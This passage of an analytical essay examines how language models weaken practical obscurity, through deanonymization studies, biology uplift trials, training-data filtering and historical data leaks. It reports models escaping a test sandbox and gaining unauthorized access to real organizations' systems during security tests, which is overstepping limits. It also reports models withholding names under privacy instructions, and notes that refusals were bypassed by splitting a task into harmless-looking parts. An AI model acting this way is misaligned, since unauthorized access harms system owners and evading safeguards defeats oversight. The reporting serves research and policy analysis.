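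The Netflix method was at a disadvantage here because it was designed for ratings, not careers. Lermen and colleagues also compared the methods on Reddit users who discussed movies, a task that suits the Netflix method better. At 99 percent precision, it still identified nobody, while the new system identified 2.8 percent of users. The new system did much better with users who had mentioned more movies. At 90 percent precision, it matched 3.1 percent of users who had mentioned just one movie in both sets of posts and 48.1 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

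Practical obscurity has largely failed for people who leave many distinctive details in public, but it still gives some protection to people who leave few. The claim that it "no longer holds" is therefore too broad.

### How well the results generalize

Most of these people were not anonymous. To know the right answers, the researchers had to either hide the identities of users who had revealed them or split one user's posts into two artificial accounts. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link their accounts may be easier to find than people who are trying to hide. In a smaller test on Reddit users who had asked for career advice, the agent identified only 9 of 36.

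They expect precision to carry over to real attacks better than recall, since a cautious system should not start guessing wildly when the targets get harder. But precision also depends on how many targets can be found at all. In most of the tests, everyone had a match waiting in the pool. The study gives a formula for other cases:

precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of targets who have a match in the pool. Among targets with a match, T is the share the attacker matches correctly and M is the share matched to the wrong person. Among targets without a match, F is the share for whom the attacker names somebody anyway. When π is small, the result depends almost entirely on F.

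Lermen and colleagues estimate that a simpler version of the system would keep about 9 percent recall at 90 percent precision even if only one target in 10,000 had a match. That would require F, the share of targets without a match that the system wrongly matches, to be about one in a million or lower. They tested 5,000 profiles without a match, so a single false match would put the measured rate 200 times too high, and finding none would not establish a rate that low. The researchers warn that their estimates vary a lot when matches are rare. The attack is thus well demonstrated against someone who probably has an account in the pool, but much less so for a blind search through strangers.

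### The Anthropic interviews

In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 anonymous interviews in which an AI interviewer asked people how they use AI at work. Anthropic had removed some identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, picked 24 interviews that seemed to discuss published work from the 125 with scientists, and had an agent look for the publications. It found six. Some were theses, which have only one author and so identify the interviewee. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

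Tianshi Li checked the matches by reading the interviews beside the publications and comparing methods, timelines and teams. The model rated a seventh match as strong, but Li rejected it because the paper in question was probably still under review. That paper may become identifiable once published.

Lermen and colleagues ran their own agent on 33 of the scientists, and it named 11. They judged two of those identifications wrong because details in the interviews contradicted the academic profiles. That left an estimated nine correct identifications, a number the researchers say they cannot fully verify.

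Li told Anthropic about the problem the day after the release. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to publication and had been advised not to share identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But its interviewer had assured participants from the general workforce that their answers "won't be personally attributed to you". Some scientists had criticized colleagues or admitted doubts about their own technical skills, so being named could have harmed them.

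Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, extended the search to all 1,250 interviews. They counted a match only if an agent named the same person in at least three of four runs, which left 43 matches, or 3.4 percent. Because agents can be consistently wrong and only the participants could confirm their identities, Wen and Li also generated 822 artificial interviews from public facts about real people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit question-and-answer forum. The best models identified the person in 47 to 48 percent of these interviews.

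The gap between 3.4 and 48 percent is partly due to the first test's stricter checking and smaller model. The people in the second test had also publicized themselves, which probably made them much easier to find. Occupation mattered too. On average, the models confidently and correctly identified 51 percent of the professors but only 6 percent of the actors, probably because a professor's publications narrow the search more than film credits shared with a large cast.

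### Old datasets and innocent requests

In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) had agents repeat older attacks without the specialized programming these once required. In the Netflix test, the agent was given a few of a subscriber's ratings, with some errors added, and had to find that subscriber among 1,000 records. Given only two ratings, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded 79.2 percent of the time, compared with 56.0 percent for the original method (60.2 percent when it was made more tolerant of wrong dates). Anthropic's Claude 4.5 did worse than the original method, at 53.3 percent.

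They also used web search histories that AOL had released in 2006. From 40 histories with many repeated clues, an agent identified ten people whose identities the researchers could corroborate from public sources. From 30 masked ChatGPT conversations, it identified only one person. That person was one of at most 12 possible users, and the researchers could confirm the identification.

Their most novel experiment tested whether agents identify people when nobody asks them to. They gave each agent two tables of ten records each, one table anonymous, with exactly one person appearing in both. The user then asked an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write more reviews also spend more. Claude 4.5 linked the person across the tables in 70 to 80 percent of cases, depending on the type of clue, and GPT-5 in 0 to 25 percent. Real data is far messier, so these rates are weak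 evidence of how often this happens in practice. Still, this is a new way for obscurity to fail, since compiling a dossier from paper files took too much work for anyone to do it by accident.

### What identification costs now

The Hacker News test provides a measured cost for the assembly-cost inequality. The 338 attempts, at $1 to $4 each, produced 226 correct names, or about $1.50 to $6 per name. If a human investigator had done equally well, taking an invented four hours per profile at an invented $50 an hour, each correct name would have cost about $300. Under these assumptions, the attack used to pay only if a name was worth more than about $300, and it now pays if a name is worth more than about $6.

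The change also matters for people who are hard to identify. If an attempt succeeds only 3.4 percent of the time, as in the full set of Anthropic interviews, $4 attempts are profitable on average when a name is worth more than about $116. At the investigator's $200 per attempt, the name would have to be worth more than about $5,800. As with the blackmailer's courthouse searches, the people who lose the most protection are those nobody previously had enough reason to look for.

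The $1 to $4 covers running the agent but not the researchers' time designing it. An attacker has to design an agent only once and can then use it on many targets. Checking the results has also become easier. Wen and Li had the models label their confidence in each answer. In the six strongest setups, 18 to 45 percent of all the names the models proposed were right, compared with 89 to 97 percent of the high-confidence ones. The remaining mistakes do little harm to the attacker but may seriously harm the people wrongly named.

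Lermen and colleagues argue that language models have reduced the cost of identifying people more than they have added new capabilities, because their system uses clues that a skilled investigator would also recognize. This seems mostly right, although Wen and Li found that three models with open weights could name 15 to 28 percent of the artificial interviewees without searching the web, and few investigators could identify that many strangers from memory. The distinction between cost and capability also matters less at a large enough scale. Matching 987 profiles against 89,000 accounts involves about 88 million possible pairs, and nobody would have paid people to compare them. Surden's constraint-rights depend on such costs, so they can disappear when costs fall, even if no one gains a new capability.

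### Defenses

Removing names does little to prevent identification. Wen and Li took 143 artificial interviews whose interviewees had been identified by at least one model, and masked the names of people, places and organizations with a standard tool. At least one model still identified the interviewee in 85.3 percent of them, because a job, a project and a date can be enough to identify someone. Replacing true details with plausible false ones cut the average success rate from 75.1 to 34.2 percent, but some models detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors.

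Rewriting the risky passages protects better than removing names. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) tested this on 53 of the Anthropic interviews that agents had matched. After standard name removal, agents still matched 26 to 40 of them, depending on the model. After rewriting with the researchers' system, AURA, they matched zero to seven. But AURA preserved only 72 to 76 percent of the information useful to researchers, against about 96 percent for name removal. A method with a mathematical privacy guarantee stopped every match at its strongest setting, but preserved none of the useful information. AURA has no such guarantee, and a better model may match interviews that the tested ones could not.

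An attacker can also combine posts that are individually harmless but were made by the same person over many years. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (2026) notes that nearly all earlier defenses rewrite each document separately, and proposes protecting the whole account history. This is a version of the mosaic problem in which the person releasing the pieces knows what they all are.

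Developers can also tell models not to identify people. In the experiment by Ko and colleagues, a privacy instruction cut Claude 4.5's unrequested linking from 77 to 7 percent with little loss of usefulness. When the user named a target, however, the instruction cut the share of tasks the model completed from 99 to 45 percent. Wen and Li found that models told to protect privacy often withheld a name they had already found. Such instructions offer little protection against someone running an open-weight model, who can leave them out. Lermen and colleagues suggest that websites limit bulk downloads, which would restore one of the obstacles that paper records posed. They are pessimistic about AI companies detecting these attacks, because each stage looks like ordinary summarizing, searching or ranking.

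### What carries over to hazardous knowledge

A literature search also involves reading a mass of prose, extracting what matters and comparing candidates, so models have probably reduced the work of finding and combining pieces of hazardous knowledge too. Misuse is hard to spot here as well. Li got around the models' refusals by dividing the task into harmless-looking parts, and someone researching a weapon could try the same.

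But once an agent proposes a name, anyone can compare that person's public biography with the clues, usually in minutes and without special equipment. The check may leave some doubt, as it did with the Anthropic interviews, but a correct name completes the task. A technical project must also work in practice. A procedure compiled from ten papers can read convincingly and still fail. Rereading it may not reveal which step is wrong, and finding out can take materials, equipment and practical experience.

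For a technical project, the inequality therefore needs another term, w, for the cost of making the result work:

p × V > (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) + k + w

Suppose a project costs $50,000. If finding and combining the information accounts for $5,000 of that, a model that did this part for free would cut the total by 10 percent. If that part accounts for $45,000, the model would cut the total by 90 percent. The identification studies show how far models can reduce the costs of finding and combining information (the c terms and k). They don't measure the cost of the remaining work (w), because identifying someone involves almost none. Trials with novices are a better guide to w.

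The identification systems could also skip hard cases, whereas someone following a procedure needs every necessary step, including any that nobody has written down.

This difference protects more in some fields than in others. Someone assembling an attack on a computer program can often test it on their own copy within seconds, so w is small and the work is fairly similar to matching names. In biology, a test may take weeks in a laboratory, and a failed test may not show what went wrong.

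## Whether AI can reassemble scattered technical knowledge, and whether that is enough to do harm

The resources needed to make a project work, w, matter only to someone who already has the right information. So the first questions are how scattered hazardous knowledge in biology is and whether a model can put it back together.

### How much is in the open

For *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for potentially misusable research among 52,713 preprints, papers posted online before peer review, from the biology server bioRxiv for 2024 and 2025. A keyword search for worrying organisms, techniques and policy terms narrowed these to 2,361, or 4.5 percent. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, then scored the 1,000 most recent of those from 0 to 5 on each of 17 criteria, most of them based on official lists of research that could be misused. The researchers flagged the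 232 papers whose average over three rounds of scoring reached 3 on any criterion.

If the older papers that passed the keyword search are similar, about 550 of the 52,713 preprints would be flagged, or roughly one in a hundred. Worrying material therefore seems thinly spread across a large literature, much as one person's convictions were spread across courthouses.

But the count is rough. GPT-4.1's three rounds of scoring did not agree closely enough on any of the 17 criteria to meet the usual standard for reliable conclusions, and agreement was worst on the criteria closest to practical use. A second model gave the same papers an average score of 0.19, compared with 1.16 from GPT-4.1. Still, the scores separated relevant papers from irrelevant ones, since a random sample of biology preprints that did not match the keyword search averaged 0.02.

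A bigger limitation is that the models read only titles and abstracts. The details that would matter to someone attempting the work are usually in the methods section, the supplements or the code. Sharma and colleagues stress that they mapped which information is available and did not measure what anyone could do with it. They also did not ask RAND's question about maps, which was whether an attacker would find each item useful and could get it elsewhere. Their screening is decent evidence that related knowledge is public and dispersed, but it can't show whether the pieces could be combined into something usable.

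It also shows how little work the finding step now takes. A keyword search and 3,000 short readings by a model narrowed 52,713 papers to 232. A preprint server that screened submissions this way could catch some risky papers early, but it would also create a list of them, which it would have to guard much as the FBI guarded its rap sheets.

### Deducing a fact that nobody wrote down

A developer can try to keep hazardous knowledge out of a model by deleting it from the training text. This fails if the model can work out the missing fact from what remains. One of the three conditions for withholding a piece successfully was that it could not be inferred in this way.

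*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model could work out a harmless secret, the identity of a city, from scattered facts. The researchers further trained GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on thousands of short examples, each giving the distance between a known city and a place called only "City 50337". Anyone with a globe could usually locate the place from three of these distances. The model saw them one at a time during training and had none of them in its prompt when the researchers asked their questions. It could still identify City 50337 as Paris, and use this to answer questions about the country and its food.

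To try to rule out shortcuts, the researchers replaced the names of five cities with random numbers, used only reference cities at least 2,000 kilometers away, and added errors to the distances. They trained ten versions of the model on about 5,000 examples for each hidden city, and these versions consistently did better than the guessing baseline.

In four other tasks, the models had to learn a coin's bias from single flips, a mathematical function from pairs of inputs and outputs, the two functions that had produced a mixed set of outputs, and the values of hidden variables, each 0 or 1, from formulas that combined them. The models beat the baselines on all five tasks, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the four that the researchers gave to both. But performance was unreliable. GPT-3.5 never learned some of the 19 functions, and smaller models had particular trouble with complex structures.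 Treutlein and colleagues left open whether the ability has practical relevance.

The city result may not transfer easily to laboratory knowledge. Every training example in the city task related to one of five hidden facts, while hints about a deleted technique would be few and scattered among billions of unrelated sentences. GPT-3.5 had also already learned a great deal about Paris, so it only had to attach a new label to that information. A deleted technique may not correspond to anything a model has already learned.

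But both models are several generations old, and the researchers did not let them reason in writing. When Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 examples in the prompt instead of training GPT-3.5 on them, it did worse and essentially failed on three tasks. For a current model that can reason at length, several of these tasks would probably be ordinary puzzles.

Later results have been mixed. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on descriptions of three invented chatbots. One always answered in German, one gave only wrong yes-or-no answers, and one used words that began with vowels. They then showed GPT-4o sample answers and asked for the chatbot's name, to test whether it would connect the behavior to the description. GPT-4o identified the German-speaking chatbot but mostly struggled with the other two. Seeing the vowel chatbot's answers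 made it less likely to give the right name. It was better at describing the behavior than at naming the chatbot.

Models can therefore sometimes recover a fact that no training document contains, but the demonstrations involve simple facts with plenty of evidence. For now, a model that can read the relevant papers while answering seems a greater threat to the protection scattering provides than one that picked up hints in training.

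### Filtering what a model learns

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested deletion on a realistic subject. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, which let them control all of the training data. Their strong filter removed every document containing two or more terms from a list of biological keywords, which amounted to 8.42 percent of the documents in the main stage of training. They measured the effect with a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge that is not itself dangerous but tends to accompany dangerous knowledge. They had trained the unfiltered model until it answered about half of the questions correctly, compared with the quarter expected from guessing.

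Filtering left the models with much less knowledge of the deleted subject, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing power that went into training.

The harder test was whether filtering would still work after retraining, because anyone who downloads a model's open weights can train it further on whatever its developer left out. Most earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, fail within several hundred steps of such retraining. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about the deleted subject. That is over ten times as much retraining as the earlier safeguards withstood, but only about 0.05 percent of the 550 billion tokens used to train the models originally. Filtering made the knowledge harder to restore,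 but an attacker with more text and computing power could presumably restore more of it.

The filtered models could still use the missing information when someone supplied it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. A different safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, helped prevent this. But none of the defenses O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attack that combined retraining with search.

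In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to prolong a model's ignorance of a subject filtered from its training data. Besides filtering, they regularly paused training to adjust the model's parameters so that it got worse at predicting text on that subject. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and checked for side effects on biology, a closely related subject. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed before it predicted medical text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data.

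With filtering alone, the largest model, which had about a billion parameters, needed 0.10 million tokens. With the new method it needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. The advantage grew with model size, and was only about 3 times in a model with 113 million parameters. The largest model also got somewhat worse at biology, though much less than at medicine.

A twentyfold difference can still be small in absolute terms. Two million tokens is perhaps a few hundred papers, and about 0.01 percent of the model's training data. If the advantage kept growing with model size, it might become a serious obstacle in much larger models, but Glarou and Jaggi tested no models above about a billion parameters.

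Filtering alone failed after 0.10 million tokens of retraining in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, while O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood 300 million, but the two experiments measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi tested how much retraining a model needed to predict medical text as well as a small unfiltered model, which is a fairly low bar. O'Brien and colleagues asked whether a larger model could answer specialist questions. Neither experiment measured how much retraining would make a model useful to someone planning harm.

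### Removing knowledge from a model but not from the world

Even if a developer filters a model's training data perfectly, the papers remain online, and other developers' models may have been trained on them. A user can also find the missing pages and give them to the filtered model, and O'Brien and colleagues showed that it can use them. The federal maps in RAND's survey similarly had substitutes.

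Filtering still restores one of the old obstacles, because someone or something must find the right documents before a filtered model can combine them. An unfiltered model can find, select and combine the pieces in a single answer, often without the user knowing that they exist. In the assembly-cost inequality, filtering raises the effort of finding and checking each piece (c₁ to cₙ) but barely changes the effort of combining them (k), because the model can still read and summarize what it receives. This is practical obscurity in roughly its original sense, and it will deter casual users more than committed ones.

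How much filtering deters people depends on how hard the missing pieces are to find. If an agent can search the open literature by itself, finding them becomes easier again, as it did in the identification experiments. Filtering would protect more if the most detailed documents were also harder to get. Sharma and colleagues propose something like this for biology, with open summaries of research and controlled access to high-risk methods. Like the rap sheets, those methods would then be protected by a rule rather than by obscurity. Filtering also has to work the first time, because a developer cannot correct copies of open weights that people have already downloaded.

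### Skill that people learn by practice

A correct procedure may still be useless to someone who lacks tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. Experts on biological weapons have long disagreed about how much protection the need for such skill provides.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) distinguish different kinds of tacit knowledge in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. Some is expert judgment that somebody could write down but usually hasn't. Some is physical, such as a steady hand or a sense of when something looks wrong. Some belongs to a group whose members each know a part. The unwritten expert judgment is a form of scattered information, kept in people's heads instead of in files, and a model may be able to supply it. The physical kind is harder to pass on in text.

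Jia and colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, think people overrate tacit knowledge as a barrier. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to carry out a whole protocol and recognize common failures in weeks to months. In their view, learning to adapt a protocol to new conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They argue that the simplest routes to harm need only the easier skills, and that calling all of these skills "tacit knowledge" makes the barrier look higher than it is. As evidence that ordinary people can learn laboratory work, they cite the roughly 131,500 biology and biomedical degrees that American institutions awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter an annual genetic engineering competition.

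In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera takes the opposite view, that laboratory skill comes from hands-on mentorship rather than reading. Delicate procedures depend on muscle and sense memory, which current AI training methods do not capture.

Jia and colleagues are right that the skills vary greatly in difficulty, but their figures on students don't establish how hard the skills are to learn alone. Most of those students had teachers, laboratories and classmates, and someone planning harm would probably lack at least the teachers. The learning times are also estimates by SecureBio's staff, based on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, not measurements of people working alone.

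The barrier was already changing before chatbots. Revill and Jefferson argued that information and communications technology had partly eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge. Video, for example, lets a viewer see how an experienced person holds an instrument, even if nobody could describe it well. Only trials can show how much further language models have lowered the barrier.

### Trials with novices

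Early trials tested planning on paper. In RAND's 2024 red-team study, small teams played attackers and drew up plans for a biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using a language model. Expert judges found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. The result is weak evidence about current models, because the teams used public versions of models that often refused to help and are now very old.

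Models have since become very good at answering biology questions for beginners. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy worked on written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 people with scientific backgrounds and programming experience took on longer coding tasks. Novices with models were about four times as accurate as those without, and beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score for comparison. But the models often did better alone than with a novice. Uplift is the added ability to complete a task that a person gains from an AI model compared with other available help. It was large in this study, but the study measured it only on computer tasks.

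The best evidence on physical work comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet, including YouTube. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Participants worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received safety training but no protocols, and had to work out which materials and equipment to use.

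The five tasks together simulated making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 percent). The difference was not significant, and the models did not significantly improve results on any single task either.

The trial had too few successes to rule out much. The 95 percent confidence interval for the main result runs from a completion rate in the model group about a quarter of the internet group's to one 2.6 times as high. Hong and colleagues therefore looked at partial progress too. For 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, more people reached the step in the model group than in the internet group. In the cell culture task, 68.8 percent of the model group succeeded, against 55.3 percent of the internet group, and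 they did so about six days sooner. In a pooled statistical analysis of all the tasks, the researchers estimated that language models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6.

Overall, the models seem to have helped modestly, and rarely enough for a beginner to finish. Participants seem to have felt the same. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, the model group became less convinced that models were helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped.

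### Bad advice or clumsy hands?

For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint project of SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back through the trial participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. Their conclusion differed from that of many readers, who had taken the trial as proof that tacit knowledge was the main barrier.

They concentrated on a task that began with a design choice participants could make entirely on a computer, followed by lab work. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials had asked for the right ones, and 12 finished the task. That made it look as if nearly everyone knew what to do but most could not do it. But many participants had requested several options, only some of them right. According to their notebooks, only 33 used the right materials in their last attempt, and 29 of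 those also used the right method.

The success rate is the product of two chances, that of choosing the right design and that of carrying it out:

original reading: 56/60 × 12/56 = 93% × 21% ≈ 20%

revised reading: 29/60 × 12/29 = 48% × 41% ≈ 20%

Both readings give the same overall result, but they differ on how much better models could help. Perfect design advice would have raised the success rate from 20 to only 21 percent on the original reading, but could have doubled it to about 41 percent on the revised one. Part of what looked like w was a failure to assemble the right information.

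The 41 percent figure is probably too high. People who chose the right design may also have been more careful at the bench, so those who chose the wrong one might have failed even with the right one. The task was one of three core tasks, and only four of the 12 people who finished it completed the other two. Even on the revised reading, bench work remains a substantial barrier.

Still, the result makes the trial less reassuring. New models can give better advice, even though they don't improve a user's hands-on skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and handle badly worded questions better. The researchers think a new trial could find more uplift.

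### What newer models still get wrong

Laboratory work also depends on deciding what to do next. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) built 20 tasks from the records of real experiments in drug discovery and genomics. In each task, an agent received everything the laboratory knew at a given point and had to choose the next step. The researchers graded its choice against what the laboratory had decided.

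OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra met 40.8 percent of the criteria and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5 percent, while the other three agents met less than a third. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right experiment to run next. One-sentence hints improved their answers, which suggests that they had the necessary knowledge but did not use it unprompted. A novice would not know which hint to give, but an expert might.

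These scores probably understate what the agents can do. Reilly and colleagues, who work at Gamow Labs, a start-up seeking partners in this field, reworked any task that a model passed too easily. An agent could also lose marks for proposing a sensible next step that differed from the laboratory's choice. But the general pattern fits what scientists report. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026), in *Scientific American*, describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT in which researchers used AI heavily but got less help from it in the laboratory.

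### The companies' biology thresholds

AI companies have to decide on safeguards before anyone can run another eight-week trial, so they set thresholds and judge each new model against them. Anthropic uses two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher threshold, CB-2, if it could in effect replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

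Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The company says that weaknesses it saw in an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, still limit how far Opus 5.5 can substitute for scarce experts. Anthropic also treats the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities, so the lower threshold no longer applies only to its most powerful models.

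Anthropic's decision and the trial by Hong and colleagues need not conflict, because they concern different models and different standards of proof. The trial measured how many novices finished a sequence of tasks with models from mid-2025. Anthropic's decision is a judgment about models from more than a year later, and it errs toward caution. The company can treat a model as able to give meaningful help without having shown that novices with the model succeed where others fail. It also said it held its judgment about the upper limit for Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

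Even a model that crossed the lower threshold would affect only part of the problem. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organization GovAI, Righetti (2025) separates three technical barriers that one person or a very small group would face in causing an epidemic. The attacker must identify a suitable pathogen, make it in a laboratory, and plan and carry out the attack without being stopped.

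Luca Righetti estimated what would happen if AI weakened the second and third barriers. In his scenario, a randomized trial finds that models enable an extra 10 percent of people with science degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and models also help people write satisfactory attack plans. The estimated number of people able to make such a virus and avoid being stopped rises from 89,000 to 981,000, about elevenfold. The annual chance of an epidemic from such an attack rises from 0.15 to about 1 percent, about sevenfold. The chance rises less than the number of people because those who gain the ability are, on average, less likely to try.

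These are guesses with very wide ranges. Righetti's 90 percent interval for the higher figure runs from 0.15 to about 13 percent, and the lower end equals the central estimate without AI. Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters gave somewhat lower central estimates, 0.1 percent without AI and 0.6 percent with it. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the completion rate on a stand-in task was 1.4 percentage points lower with models, far from the 10-point increase in Righetti's scenario. The trial provides no evidence that the models of 2025 had reached that scenario, but it can't show how close the models of late 2026 are.

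### People who already have the skill

Trials with novices may also miss the people who matter most. A trained biologist already has much of the practical skill, so help with information removes a larger share of the total effort they need.

Some evidence suggests that skilled people benefit. Anthropic reported in 2026 that biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on written exercises with a model and 0.37 with the internet alone, although even their best plans were not fully workable. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (September 2026) covered the company's announcement that it had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". The announcement shows that the concern about skilled users is not hypothetical, but it does not show how much the models helped these scientists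 or what they intended.

Far more people have access to a chatbot than have advanced biological training, and scattering may still protect against those without the training. But they are also the people least able to cause serious harm, even with a correct procedure. Scattering was always a weaker defense against trained people, because they know which papers to read and which claims to distrust, much as Judge Warren said of Howard Morland.

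### Computer security has fewer physical steps

In computer security, where testing is quick, a model can often do the testing too. It can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again, so the same system can assemble the knowledge and use it.

Incidents at two companies in 2026 showed how short the distance from technical knowledge to harm has become. In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the working systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic reviewed its own records in response. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations during security tests.

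The incidents show that w can be close to zero in computer security, at least for some targets, although Anthropic saw no sign that Opus 5.5 could develop new kinds of offensive capability. The incidents are not a fair measure of what a novice could do, because companies were deliberately testing the models' hacking skills. No comparable incident has occurred in biology, where Hong and colleagues' participants needed eight weeks, a fully equipped laboratory and a good deal of luck.

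Scattering also could not have hidden the flaw used in the OpenAI incident, because nobody had documented it. The models found what they needed by examining the system itself, which a biologist can rarely do as quickly. When a model can find a flaw directly, hiding old reports of similar flaws only slows it down, and the system's owner has to fix the flaw.

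## Why free copying breaks the comparison with paper files

Someone seeking scattered dangerous information has to find the pieces and fit them together, but someone who steals a finished collection skips that work. When files were on paper, stealing a large collection was also laborious, because somebody had to carry the files away or copy them page by page. Two American cases, one involving paper and the other computers, show how much this has changed.

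### Copying the Pentagon Papers

In 1967, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara ordered a secret history of American policy in Vietnam, later known as the Pentagon Papers. It ran to 7,000 pages in 47 volumes. According to Famous Trials, an online archive of court cases, officials made only fifteen copies. Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst who had worked on the study and turned against the war, had access to one copy and kept volumes of it in his office safe. In the fall of 1969 he began taking them out in a briefcase, a few at a time, to photocopy at an advertising agency.

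Each page took several seconds, and the first session lasted until 5:30 in the morning. At an assumed five seconds a page, one copy of the study would take nearly ten hours of machine time, not counting the handling. Ellsberg also wanted a set he could take to a commercial copy shop without raising questions, so he laid strips of cardboard across the glass to hide the "top secret" markings, and his daughter helped cut the markings off some of the copies. In testimony from Famous Trials' *United States v Daniel Ellsberg and Anthony Russo*, the agency's owner remembered sessions over ten days to two weeks. An oral history in the NZ Herald describes many nights of copying over eight months. The accounts may differ because the owner was describing only the sessions at her own office.

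In the spring of 1971, the New York Times reporter Neil Sheehan had to copy the Pentagon Papers again. Ellsberg had let him read them but not copy them, so Sheehan waited until Ellsberg went on vacation and asked his newspaper for $600. The machines at the first copy shop broke down. The man who ran the second shop got nervous when he saw the classification markings, and Sheehan reassured him with a made-up story about Harvard professors. The man later told the FBI everything. Copying 7,000 pages took money, machines and other people's help, and any of these could have given Sheehan away.

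Even so, photocopying already left the originals in place, a feature people now associate with digital theft. Ellsberg testified that he returned each volume on the next working day, so anyone checking the safe between copying sessions would have found nothing missing. Sheehan told a Times lawyer that the papers "were not stolen, but copied", according to a 1971 legal memo obtained by The Intercept (2023).

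The government also had no way to recall the copies. When a court temporarily stopped the Times from publishing in June 1971, Ellsberg had another set delivered to the Washington Post. The photocopier had thus already weakened the protection of paper, leaving only the time it took to copy each page.

### Stealing 22 million people's records

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) is the US government's human resources agency. Its files included background investigations of people who needed security clearances, with details of their finances, drug use, mental health and relatives. In May 2014 a hacker logged in with a contractor's credentials and installed software to get back in later. Krebs on Security (2016) gives the timeline from a House committee's investigation. The intruder copied the background files in July and August, copied 4.2 million personnel records in December, and began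 copying fingerprints in March 2015. OPM noticed the first sign of this intruder on April 15, 2015, about eleven months after the login.

OPM's *Cybersecurity Resource Center* puts the total at about 22.1 million people. The background records covered 19.7 million applicants and 1.8 million others, mostly spouses and partners, and about 5.6 million records included fingerprints. If the applicants' files had averaged only ten pages each, a photocopier like Ellsberg's, running nonstop at five seconds a page, would have needed about 31 years to copy them.

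The effort of a theft has a fixed part, getting in, and a part that grows with the amount taken:

effort = entry + (number of records × effort per record)

The effort of taking each file limited what a thief could steal on paper, but computers nearly eliminate it. Getting into OPM still took skill, and an earlier intruder had stolen manuals that mapped the network. Once inside, though, an intruder could take twenty million files with little more effort than twenty thousand. Security Affairs quotes Michael Daniel, the White House cybersecurity coordinator, who said that nobody during the Cold War would have seen OPM as a target for espionage. He attributed this partly to "the nature of paper files".

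In March 2014 another government team warned OPM about the earlier intruder, and OPM staff watched that hacker's movements for about two months to learn more. They expelled the hacker in late May and thought they had solved the problem, but the second intruder was already inside. Digital copying leaves evidence only in a computer system's activity logs, and OPM kept too few. According to Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016), the House report concluded that "the country will never know with complete certainty" what the attackers took. Krebs on Security reports that an intelligence source asked whether people able to steal the files unnoticed could also have changed them, for example to grant a clearance to a spy. Brian Krebs had heard no good answer to that question.

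People could change their stolen passwords, but not their fingerprints or their past. "There's no fixing it," former CIA director Michael Hayden says in the *Cyber Aware Case Study* from ODNI, the office that oversees US intelligence agencies. He says the data will remain useful to China until the people in it "age off".

### Split files and duplicated files

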